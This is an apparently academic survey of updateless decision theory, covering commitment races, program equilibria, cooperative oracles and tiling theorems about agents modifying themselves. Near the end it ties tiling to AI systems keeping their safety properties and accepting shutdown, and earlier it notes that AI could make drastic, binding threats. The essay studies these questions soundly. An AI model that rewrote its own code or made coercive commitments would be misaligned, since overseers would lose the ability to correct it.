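As in Osborne's version, subgame perfection rules out the threat to fight, since accommodating is better for the incumbent once the entrant is in. The entrant therefore enters, and the incumbent gets 1.

If the entrant can see the incumbent's policy before deciding whether to enter, a policy of fighting keeps the entrant out and earns the incumbent 2, so fighting is the best policy ex ante. An updateful incumbent can't have this policy without an outside way to bind itself, because it would accommodate if entry occurred, and the entrant can see that too.

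The policy has a cost if it sometimes fails to deter. Suppose an entrant that means to stay out enters by mistake with probability ε. The updateless incumbent then fights, although it knows that accommodating would now be better. Its policy is worth

$$2(1-\varepsilon)+(-1)\varepsilon=2-3\varepsilon.$$

A policy of accommodating is worth 1, because the entrant then chooses to enter. Fighting is the better policy as long as ε, the probability that the entrant slips and enters anyway, is below 1/3. The same calculation applies if the entrant never slips but misreads the policy with probability ε and enters for that reason.

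The incumbent can do better still by fighting only slightly more than half the time. If it would fight with probability *f*, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f*, which is negative once *f* exceeds ½, so this policy deters entry as well as always fighting does. An accidental entry then gives the incumbent about 0 on average instead of −1, so the policy is worth about 2 − 2ε.

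Trembling-hand perfection also allows for mistakes, but it rules out the threat. Each player takes the other's strategy as given, so the entrant's plan to stay out does not depend on what the incumbent would do.

| Incumbent's policy | Entrant plans to stay out regardless | Entrant sees the policy and responds |
|---|---|---|
| fight | 2 − 3ε | 2 − 3ε |
| accommodate | 2 − ε | 1 |

Fighting has the same value in both columns. By dropping the threat, the incumbent gains 2ε if the entrant would stay out anyway, but loses 1 − 3ε if the entrant would notice the change and enter.

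### Moving first

An incumbent with a visible policy acts as a Stackelberg leader. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm sets its output first and a second firm observes this and responds. A leader that can commit to any strategy, including a randomised one, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply.

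Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to threats and promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, as long as the other side knows about it. Schelling's bargainers need some way to bind themselves, such as publicly staking their reputation. An updateless agent doesn't need one, but the other side must still be able to tell what its policy is, as the driver can in Parfit's hitchhiker.

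The ultimatum game has the same structure. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Since any positive offer is better than nothing, the responder accepts even $1 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But if the proposer can see that the responder would reject anything below $9, its best reply is to offer $9. Rejecting $8 would leave the responder worse off once the offer had arrived, just as fighting leaves the incumbent worse off once the entrant is in.

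A visible policy gives an agent an advantage only over someone who responds to it. The proposer could also commit in advance to offering $1 whatever the responder's policy is. The responder would then reject the offer, and both players would get nothing.

### Two drivers who both want to lead

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose Ann and Ben have these payoffs, with Ann's listed first:

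| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ann goes straight | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |

In the two equilibria without randomisation, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of 1.9.

If Ann commits to a policy of going straight and Ben learns this before he chooses his own policy, his best reply is to swerve, so she gets 3 and he gets 1. If Ben commits first, the payoffs are reversed. Each driver therefore gets 2 more by committing first than by committing second. If both commit to going straight before either learns the other's policy, both get −8.

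Whether it is worth trying to lead depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose Ann can commit to going straight now, or wait and respond to whatever Ben has done, and that if both wait, both swerve. If she thinks Ben will wait with probability *r*, committing is worth

$$3r-8(1-r)=11r-8,$$

and waiting is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*. She should commit if *r* is above 0.9. If each driver thinks the other is 95% likely to wait, each expects 2.45 from committing and 1.95 from waiting. Both commit, and they crash. Each has correctly chosen the policy that looks best under her or his own prior, but both priors were badly wrong about the other driver.

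### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) generalises the drivers' predicament to agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, those that commit early largely control what the others do.

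A commitment is "early" relative to another agent's choice if that agent has learned of it, or worked it out, by the time it chooses, regardless of clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it soon. But real agents need time to work out what their commitments would lead to. They would benefit as a group from learning more first, even though each does better individually by committing sooner.

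In Kokotajlo's main example, two agents think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

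Two reasonable standards of fairness can lead to incompatible demands. Suppose two agents must divide 10 units of a resource, and get nothing if they can't agree. The first can use all 10 units, but the second can use only 4. The Nash solution gives them 6 and 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 7.14 and 2.86, which is about 71% of the most each can use. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 11.14, which is more than the 10 units available, so both get nothing.

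Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming will face pressure to commit sooner than is wise, because they will weigh the benefits of further thought against those of committing early. To the objection that costly fights are rare among people, he answers that they do happen, especially where there is anarchy, and that AI systems able to alter their own code could make drastic commitments more easily and credibly than people can. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

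### Can information harm an updateless agent?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that becoming updateless doesn't get agents out of such races and may make them worse. An agent that lets its action depend on what the other side does can always make the best reply to it. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight exactly when the other swerves will never crash into someone whose action is already fixed. But an opponent who can predict this policy will go straight and collect 3, because the driver will swerve. An agent that ignores what the other side does can't be exploited this way, but it risks a crash. Even thinking about what the other side is likely to do can reveal that side's commitments, so an agent might decide to commit before thinking any further.

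Yudkowsky replied in the comments that updatelessness, as he understood it, was not a fear of information. When an updateless agent learns something, it responds as its past self would have wanted. It can always act as it would have acted in ignorance, so it never needs to stay ignorant to keep to its plans. Information could harm it only if another agent punished it specifically for learning something, and Yudkowsky thinks the punisher would lose by doing so.

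Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said that calling them scared of information had been something of a caricature. The problem he raised comes earlier, when the agent decides which of its future actions will depend on which information. It must decide this using its prior, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash, as two agents with different ideas of fairness may. He had seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would all start with beliefs that let them coordinate. Greater intelligence may not help, since it also makes the other side harder to deal with, and he compared the task to beating a copy of yourself at Go.

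Yudkowsky's point answers the worry that information itself does damage. But in the example of Ann and Ben, the damage comes from their priors. Each assigns a probability of 0.95 to the other waiting, and a policy that is optimal under that prior can still lead to a crash.

Another participant suggested that when an updateless driver finds that the other driver has committed to going straight, she should go straight often enough to make him regret the commitment, rather than always swerve. With the payoffs above, if Ann goes straight with probability *x* against such a driver, Ben expects 3 − 11*x*. Once *x* exceeds 1/11, this is less than the 2 he would get if both swerved. Ann loses little if the policy deters him. If it doesn't, she expects about 0.18 with *x* near 1/11, instead of the 1 she would get by swerving. Soto asked why Ben should be expected to give way to Ann's notion of fairness,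 when he could equally well adopt a policy of punishing notions that differ from his own.

### Several updateless agents

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski argues more generally that the concept of UDT itself breaks down when there are several agents. An updateless agent has an advantage against updateful opponents because it settles its policy first and they respond. Two updateless agents have to settle their policies at the same time, without looking at what the other has chosen. Demski describes the result as a "race to make the most uninformed decision". The race also leaves each agent less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing a single act.

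Ordinary players in a simultaneous game can't see each other's choices either, but they can use past experience to guess what the others will do. According to Demski, most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium involve this kind of learning, in real or imagined repetitions of the game. An agent that doesn't let experience change its policy loses this help. But repetition also creates many new equilibria, some of them very bad, like that of the writer who overworked for fear of permanent idleness.

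The selves of a single agent avoid this problem because it is reasonable to assume they share a prior. Separate agents who disregard what they have learned have no reason to share one. In practice, people hold similar beliefs largely because they have long experience of the same world, and an updateless agent sets that experience aside. Demski still thinks it is right to be updateless about ordinary facts. He suggests that agents might learn from experience to handle particular problems as UDT does, though he isn't sure this would help them coordinate.

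Updatelessness alone gives players no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because there is no observation to disregard. Suppose each of two players can cooperate or defect, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets −1 and the other gets 2. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does. A policy of cooperating has a higher expected payoff than a policy of defecting only if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than one half.

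Slepnev's rule for players with a shared payoff doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player most prefers the outcome where she alone defects. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he was a bit worried that the rule excludes even a perfectly symmetrical dilemma. But he took the exclusion as a sign that the rule was sound, because cooperating safely in the dilemma requires detailed proofs about the other player. He wanted to find the limits of decision theory, and he places the Prisoner's Dilemma outside them. He thinks game theory will never be reduced to decision theory, and he compares the attempt to going back from Einstein to Newton.

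### Programs that read each other

If each player's policy could depend on the other's, cooperation might become an equilibrium. In a program game, the players submit computer programs to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had studied such games in the 1980s.

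The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 1. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is brittle, however, since two versions that differ by a single character defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that instead try to prove things about each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although it might seem that each would wait for the other, or that mutual defection would be just as consistent. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that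 if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of S, so the system can prove the conditional, and therefore S. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the formal system proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so it gets a payoff of 1 when it could have gotten 2 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

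| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten version of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write another that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues also stress that the setting is artificial, since it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations.

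Proofs may be out of reach if the other program is, say, a large neural network. A program can instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe an earlier solution of Oesterheld's, in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. Sooner or later one of the nested simulations cooperates outright and the process ends. Against this program, an opponent that cooperates with probability *c* expects

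$$2[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)c]-c=2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)c,$$

so full cooperation is its best reply whenever ε is below ½. The method doesn't extend directly to three players, because each simulation would start up to two more and the total could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which keeps the simulations in step.

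Program equilibrium allows cooperation, but it also allows many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that the players can reach any payoffs that their independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't prevent her from getting. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome. So is one in which one player always cooperates and gets 0, while the other cooperates half the time and gets 1.5. In Chicken the minimum is 1, so each driver has a possible equilibrium in which she gets 3 and the other gets 1, and each would like to be the first to submit a program that enforces her favourite. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games, programs like FairBot turn the original problem into a coordination or bargaining problem without showing how to solve it. Slepnev had predicted that this line of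 work would lead to a "zoo of solutions" with no single best one, and in the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* he says that this is what happened.

The players may also know less about each other than these programs do. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is found out and punished with probability *t*, and otherwise passes for a cooperator, defecting is worth 2(1 − *t*). Cooperating is worth 1, so it is better when *t* exceeds ½. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model partial knowledge by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other program might be. Their model reduces to an ordinary program game with full transparency and to the original game with none. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria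 could sustain and the amount that emerged in an evolutionary model where more successful programs became more common.

### Choosing among consistent predictions

Another proposal directly addresses the choice between equilibria. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Its answers must match what the programs do after receiving them, but more than one set of answers may meet this condition. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with whatever probability the oracle gives for the other's cooperation. The oracle could then correctly report any probability from 0 to 1, as long as it reports the same one for both players.

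In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes choosing a Pareto optimal set of oracle answers, meaning that no other consistent set would make one player better off without making another worse off. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects a payoff of *p*, so the oracle reports 1 and both cooperate. The oracle always reports accurately what a program does, and only determines which of several self-fulfilling predictions comes true.

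The second post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series, on bargaining, builds on Yudkowsky's idea for dealing with people who have a different notion of fairness. Consider an ultimatum game over $10 in which the responder thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4. If she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer, who would keep $6, expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. He then has no reason to offer less than $5, but if he sincerely disagrees about what is fair, the two still reach a deal most of the time.

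The post applies the same approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player thinks that she should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give her 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which she falls short of 1.1, she insists that the other get at least 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them a utility *v* that satisfies

$$v=0.8-0.1(1.1-v),$$

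or about 0.77. Their disagreement costs each of them 0.23 compared with full cooperation, whereas Kokotajlo's two bargainers ended up at war.

Pareto optimality is useful here only if it is restricted to certain agents. Suppose a spectator with no moves wants the two players to do badly. Any change that helps the players hurts the spectator, so every outcome counts as Pareto optimal. This case appears in the *Cooperative Oracles* post on stratified optima, and the remedy is to ignore agents whose choices and preferences the players' programs never refer to.

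Cooperative oracles leave two large gaps. If the players maximise expected utility given the oracle's answers, both defect, and there is no better consistent set of answers to choose. The method therefore relies on players who are already willing to match each other's cooperation. It also takes each player's idea of fairness as given, and Garrabrant says that how to define it is wide open. Slepnev lost his early enthusiasm for reflective oracles because he thought that, to get beyond mutual defection, the oracle would need "a will of its own" that pulled the players towards better outcomes, which amounts to imposing a solution on them.

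### Making conflict cheaper

Agents that can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their conflicts less damaging. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Roughly, the agents reduce the damage that conflict does while committing to bargain as if the damage were unchanged.

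Chicken shows why it matters whether agents can commit to a policy. Suppose Ann and Ben fit their cars with bumpers that reduce each driver's loss in a crash from 8 to 1. If they respond to the smaller loss, each goes straight with probability 1/3 instead of 1/10 in the equilibrium where both randomise, and each driver's expected payoff falls from 1.9 to about 1.67. If they keep driving as though they would still lose 8, they crash one time in a hundred, as before, and each expects 1.97, so the bumpers help them only if they can keep to their old policies.

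## Would an updateless agent want to change its own later decisions?

Ann and Ben gain from their bumpers only if each keeps driving as though a crash would still mean a loss of 8. An agent that expects its later selves to drop a good policy has a reason to interfere with them, for instance by signing a contract or rewriting its own program. An updateless agent should have no such reason, because its later selves already act on the policy that looked best at the start. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this, and the proof needs more assumptions than one might expect.

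### Trust between selves

Here, one self "trusts" a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Any claim of trust is relative to a list of possible modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so that they repeat from one self to the next like tiles across a floor.

A single property rarely tiles by itself. The student with a present bias could be updateless and still distrust tomorrow's self, who has a different utility function and will skip the work. Today she values doing the work at +0.25, so she would accept any modification that made her do it, as long as its drawbacks came to less than 0.25. The updateless rule can therefore tile only together with other properties, such as a fixed prior and a fixed utility function.

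CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that the predictor will scan it and fill the boxes on Tuesday, and that it will choose on Wednesday. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that will take one box can expect $979,000 more than one that will take both. On Monday the agent can still influence the prediction, so CDT recommends rewriting its Wednesday self to take one box, at any price up to that difference. Once the boxes are full, the agent would refuse the rewrite even if it were free.

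An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem without modifying itself, but in counterfactual mugging it would want to change its later decision. Before the coin toss, it would pay up to $45 to become an agent that pays if the coin lands heads. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that such an agent has an incentive to modify itself even though doing so is risky.

An agent that rewrites itself this way still differs from one that has been updateless from the start. According to *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, powerful agents would make themselves updateless only about future decisions, and would have no strong reason to ignore what they already know. In the post's example, Omega offers $10 if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000 to agents that would have declined the $10. Before the toss, a policy of declining is worth $500 on average and accepting is worth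 $5, so an agent would bind itself to decline. But if it learns that the coin landed tails before it hears of the bargain, taking the $10 seems to be its best option.

Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another one as in some sense inconsistent. A defender of CDT could reply, as Parfit argued about the man who took a drug to resist a robber, that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally when someone rewards irrational acts. On that view, CDT's failure to tile shows only that the predictor rewards people who take one box.

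### From proofs to expected utility

Researchers first studied tiling in agents that act only on what they can prove. *Working through a small tiling result* illustrates the difficulty using a program that is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its programmer wants every program in the chain of successors to keep taking the chocolate. The obvious design takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor and every program after it will take the chocolate too.

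This program cannot accept an exact copy of itself. To do so, it would have to prove that any program its copy can prove good is good. That includes a program that refuses chocolate, so it would have to prove "if this refuser is provably good, then it is good". By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, it could then prove the false statement that the refuser is good.

The post suggests getting around this with a revised program, which requires only that whenever a successor accepts a further program, a proof will exist at that time that the further program is good in the same sense. The revised program accepts a copy of itself. But it still rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, and the post describes the fix as brittle.

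In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues start from his observation and study agents that maximise expected utility. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work with him on tiling, Demski says he has lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious.

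### A model of self-modification

In Demski and colleagues' model, the agent's memory is part of what it observes. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning that each forces the agent to respond in a certain way to one or more other observations, whatever its policy would otherwise have prescribed.

For every action by which an agent modifies itself, there is another that looks the same but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to, so well that no observer can tell the difference.

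The effective policy describes what the agent will outwardly do once all its modifications have taken effect. The procedure for finding it starts with the original policy. Each step replaces one self-modifying act with its look-alike and writes the responses that the act forces into the policy, until no self-modifying acts remain. The model allows only problems where this procedure ends and gives the same result whatever order the acts are replaced in, which rules out two modifications that overwrite each other.

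Counterfactual mugging with an extra step gives a small example. In the morning the agent hears Omega's rules, and at noon Omega tosses the coin. Before noon the agent can buy a chip for $1 that fixes its answer if Omega asks for the $10. One kind of chip makes it pay and another makes it refuse. A dummy chip, also $1, looks the same and does nothing. Omega correctly predicts what the agent will do, with or without a chip. The ex ante values in dollars are:

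| In the morning | Pays on heads | Refuses on heads |
|---|---|---|
| leaves itself alone | 45 | 0 |
| fits the dummy | 44 | −1 |

Under the policy "fit the paying chip, then refuse", the chip overrides the refusal. The effective policy is therefore "fit the dummy, then pay", which is worth $44.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes that the decision problem is fair. Write eff(π) for the effective policy of π. A problem is fair in the required sense if

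$$\text{eff}(\pi_1)=\text{eff}(\pi_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad E[u\mid\pi_1]=E[u\mid\pi_2].$$

The agent's payoff may depend on everything it does or would do, but not on how it comes to do it. Punishing agents for walking east would be fair, since they can walk in another direction, but it would be unfair to punish them for running on one kind of processor or for being written in C++ instead of Python.

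By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy in a fair problem. The effective policy eff(π) of any self-modifying policy π contains no modifications, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, so by fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has a counterpart without modifications that is just as good.

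The result allows ties. If the chips were free, the agent could either fit the paying chip or leave itself alone and then pay, since both plans would be worth $45.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Fairness can also fail in less contrived ways. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker cannot read the motorist's policy but can scan her for a working chip that would make her pay. With the chip, she earns 9,900 minus its price. Without it, he leaves her in the desert, even if her policy is to pay. An updateless motorist would then buy the chip. If the driver could see only that she had fitted some device, a dummy would get her the same ride, and she would not need a real chip because she would pay anyway.

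### Trusting a choice that one cannot foresee

Demski and colleagues do not find Theorem 1 very satisfying. UDT 1.1 fixes every response in a single calculation, so no self has to trust another. Even if the agent repeats the calculation at each decision point, it doesn't reason in any significant way about its other selves.

Their objection comes from the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated in 2013. Under this principle, a tiling theorem must allow for an earlier self that cannot work out in advance what its later self will do. The earlier self must base its trust on more general knowledge, such as the rule the later self follows. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can anticipate, but that nobody realistically can. He does not think tiling results built on reflective oracles would solve the problem,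 because the agent could learn from such an oracle what its later self will do.

UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses one response at a time and remains uncertain about the others. Theorem 2 applies to it if the problem is fair and meets Policy Coordination, which requires every act in a policy at least as good as the agent's to look at least as good as the agent's own act. Without that condition, an agent stuck pressing the red button twice would gain $5 if it could press green and force its second press to be green too.

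The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some observation, UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every act that leaves it unchanged. It then performs that act, so its policy is self-modifying. By fairness, the effective policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's act after the same observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. But that act is the look-alike, which leaves the agent unchanged, so this contradicts the strict preference.

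The answer depends almost entirely on Policy Coordination. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent trusts its later choices only by assuming they are good, without reasoning about how it makes them.

### The third theorem

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five other assumptions. The name of one assumption includes "argmax", which means the option with the highest value.

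- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying act changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying act is worth as much as its look-alike combined with the response it would have forced.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent values "whichever later response belongs to the best pair of responses" at least as highly as the best pair it can name.
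- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what the rule will select.

The proof starts with the value of a modification and replaces one thing at a time without lowering that value. In the chip example, the morning self reasons about each kind of chip as follows.

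| What it evaluates | Why the step is allowed | Paying chip | Refusing chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| fitting the chip | starting point | 44 | −1 |
| fitting the dummy, then giving the answer the chip would have forced | Fine-Grained Fairness | 44 | −1 |
| the best unmodified act, then that answer | at least as good as fitting the dummy | 45 | 0 |
| the best unmodified act, then the best answer | at least as good as the forced answer | 45 | 45 |
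| the best unmodified act, then whichever answer belongs to the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax | 45 | 45 |
| the best unmodified act, then whichever answer looks best on its own | Action Coordination | 45 | 45 |
| the best unmodified act | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | 45 | 45 |

The morning self's best unmodified act is to leave itself alone, so it has no reason to buy either chip. In the fourth row it still considers a particular answer, "pay". In the fifth and sixth rows it considers only a description of the answer, and in the last row it can drop the description because it is certain that its later self will follow the rule. The theorem therefore respects the Vingean principle, at least formally, since the morning self knows how its later self will choose but need not know which answer it will give.

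Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption to accept. Suppose the morning self values paying at $45 and refusing at $0. It is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, but only 90% sure that the rule will select paying. Leaving its later decision alone is then worth 0.9 × 45 = $40.50, so it buys the paying chip, which is worth $44. It would buy the chip whenever it was less than 44/45 (about 97.8%) sure, and if the chip were free, it would take it given any doubt at all.

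Fine-Grained Fairness rules out cases where the modification and the later choice are evidence of different things. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose the agent expects its twin to match its choice with probability 0.9 if it installs a chip that forces it to cooperate, with probability 0.6 if it cooperates without the chip, and with certainty if it defects. The chip is then worth 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 before its price, unforced cooperation is worth 0.2, and defecting is worth 0. The agent would buy any chip that cost less than 0.6, although its outward behaviour is the same whether or not its cooperation is forced.

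An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, requires a stricter form of coordination, in which the agent is certain that learning one of its responses would never change which response is best elsewhere. The button game fails this condition because the better second press is whichever color was pressed first. The game can still satisfy Action Coordination if each self thinks the other is more than one-third likely to press green, since green then looks best on its own and is also part of the best pair.

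### What the theorems leave out

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent can be unsure what it will choose, but it must either judge the value of that choice as accurately as if it knew, or overestimate it.

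The proof also uses expectations about expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework in which an agent can do this without contradicting itself. Demski and colleagues think that using this framework would improve the theorem, but no real agent could do the computations it requires.

The permitted modifications are also very simple. They always succeed, and the changes they make cannot depend on the current policy. In Theorem 3, each alters a single response, whereas replacing the agent's whole decision rule would alter a great many, possibly infinitely many. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax this limit considerably, but not to remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never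 have seen all the consequences.

A later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choice. The draft is unsigned, undated and unreviewed. It appears on the website of a mathematics PhD student who works on AI alignment and whose page *Welcome to my digital garden!* gives his name only as Ed.

The draft first lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so the error does not grow in the remaining steps, and the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. The morning self that was 90% sure fell within this bound, since it undervalued its later choice by $4.50 and preferred the chip by $3.50.

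The draft then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results. It argues that the average error and the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself both shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. Its main theorem still requires two conditions. The agent's response to one observation must give no evidence about its response to the other, and one unmodified first response must be best whatever the second response is. The chip example meets the second condition, since the agent always does $1 better by leaving itself alone than by fitting the dummy. The button game does not, because the better first press depends on the second.

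According to the draft, an agent needs neither condition if it commits to trying every combination of responses again and again, but less and less often. It never has to try a real modification, because the look-alike followed by the forced response has the same value. This works only for an agent that faces the same decision indefinitely often, and the draft acknowledges that an agent that acts only once cannot use it.

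A guarantee about averages is also weaker than the original theorem. An agent could satisfy it and still want to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because those rounds make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. But the agent would need only one of those rounds to make a permanent modification.

### Does an agent need to tile?

Demski and colleagues want to apply tiling to AI systems. An AI system whose safety properties tiled would not remove them if it gained access to its own code. If the earlier party is a person and the later one is an AI system, the definition of tiling describes when people can justifiably trust the system's decisions. If the AI system is the earlier party and a person is the later one, the definition describes a system that is content to let people modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues say that the theorems are still far from yielding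 significant practical advice on any of this.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* questions whether a designer should insist on tiling from the start. The usual argument is that if an agent would make itself updateless at the first opportunity, its designer might as well build it that way. According to the post, a designer could instead deny an immature agent the means to modify itself, or make it trust only its designers to change its code. An agent that lacked the means to modify itself would not tile, but the post argues that this is not a terrible problem, since any agent that is part of the physical world may be unable to guarantee what its future selves will do. The post favors letting an agent keep learning until it knows at least as much as its designers before it commits to a policy.

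## Is the earlier self's prior the right one to act on?

The tiling theorems concern an earlier self that does not want to change its later selves. The later self in counterfactual mugging may be less satisfied with the policy of paying, because she knows that the coin landed on heads and that she is giving up $10 for a prize she will never receive.

### The case for refusing

An updateful agent can accept nearly everything the updateless agent claims, including that paying was the better policy before the toss and that she would gladly have bound herself to it. But she did not bind herself, and the $45 was an average over two outcomes, one of which she now knows did not happen. So even if she wishes she had bound herself, she can still have no reason to pay.

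Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this position in 2004. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, quotes their view that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They do not regard this as a defect in the agents. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives an example much like Parfit's robber. Stormy would not blackmail Donald over an indiscretion if she knew he was irrational enough to expose her, even though exposing her would hurt him more than paying. On the standard view, exposing her would still be irrational.

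In the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if he predicted that the agent would take the right one. The agent reads a note from him saying that he did so, and she therefore knows that taking the left box will kill her. Yet a policy of taking it even then has only a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of killing her and saves her $100. Unless she values her life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars, that policy is better ex ante, so an updateless agent takes the left box after reading the note and dies.

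### Which replies beg the question?

Defenders of updatelessness often reply that a rule shouldn't recommend its own replacement, as CDT and EDT both do in some problems. Meacham shows that the two theories do this even for agents who don't expect to forget anything, change their values or break the rule. But the updateful agent already accepts that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and she will treat the wish to self-modify as another example. The reply therefore persuades only someone who already thinks that the earlier self must approve of the rule.

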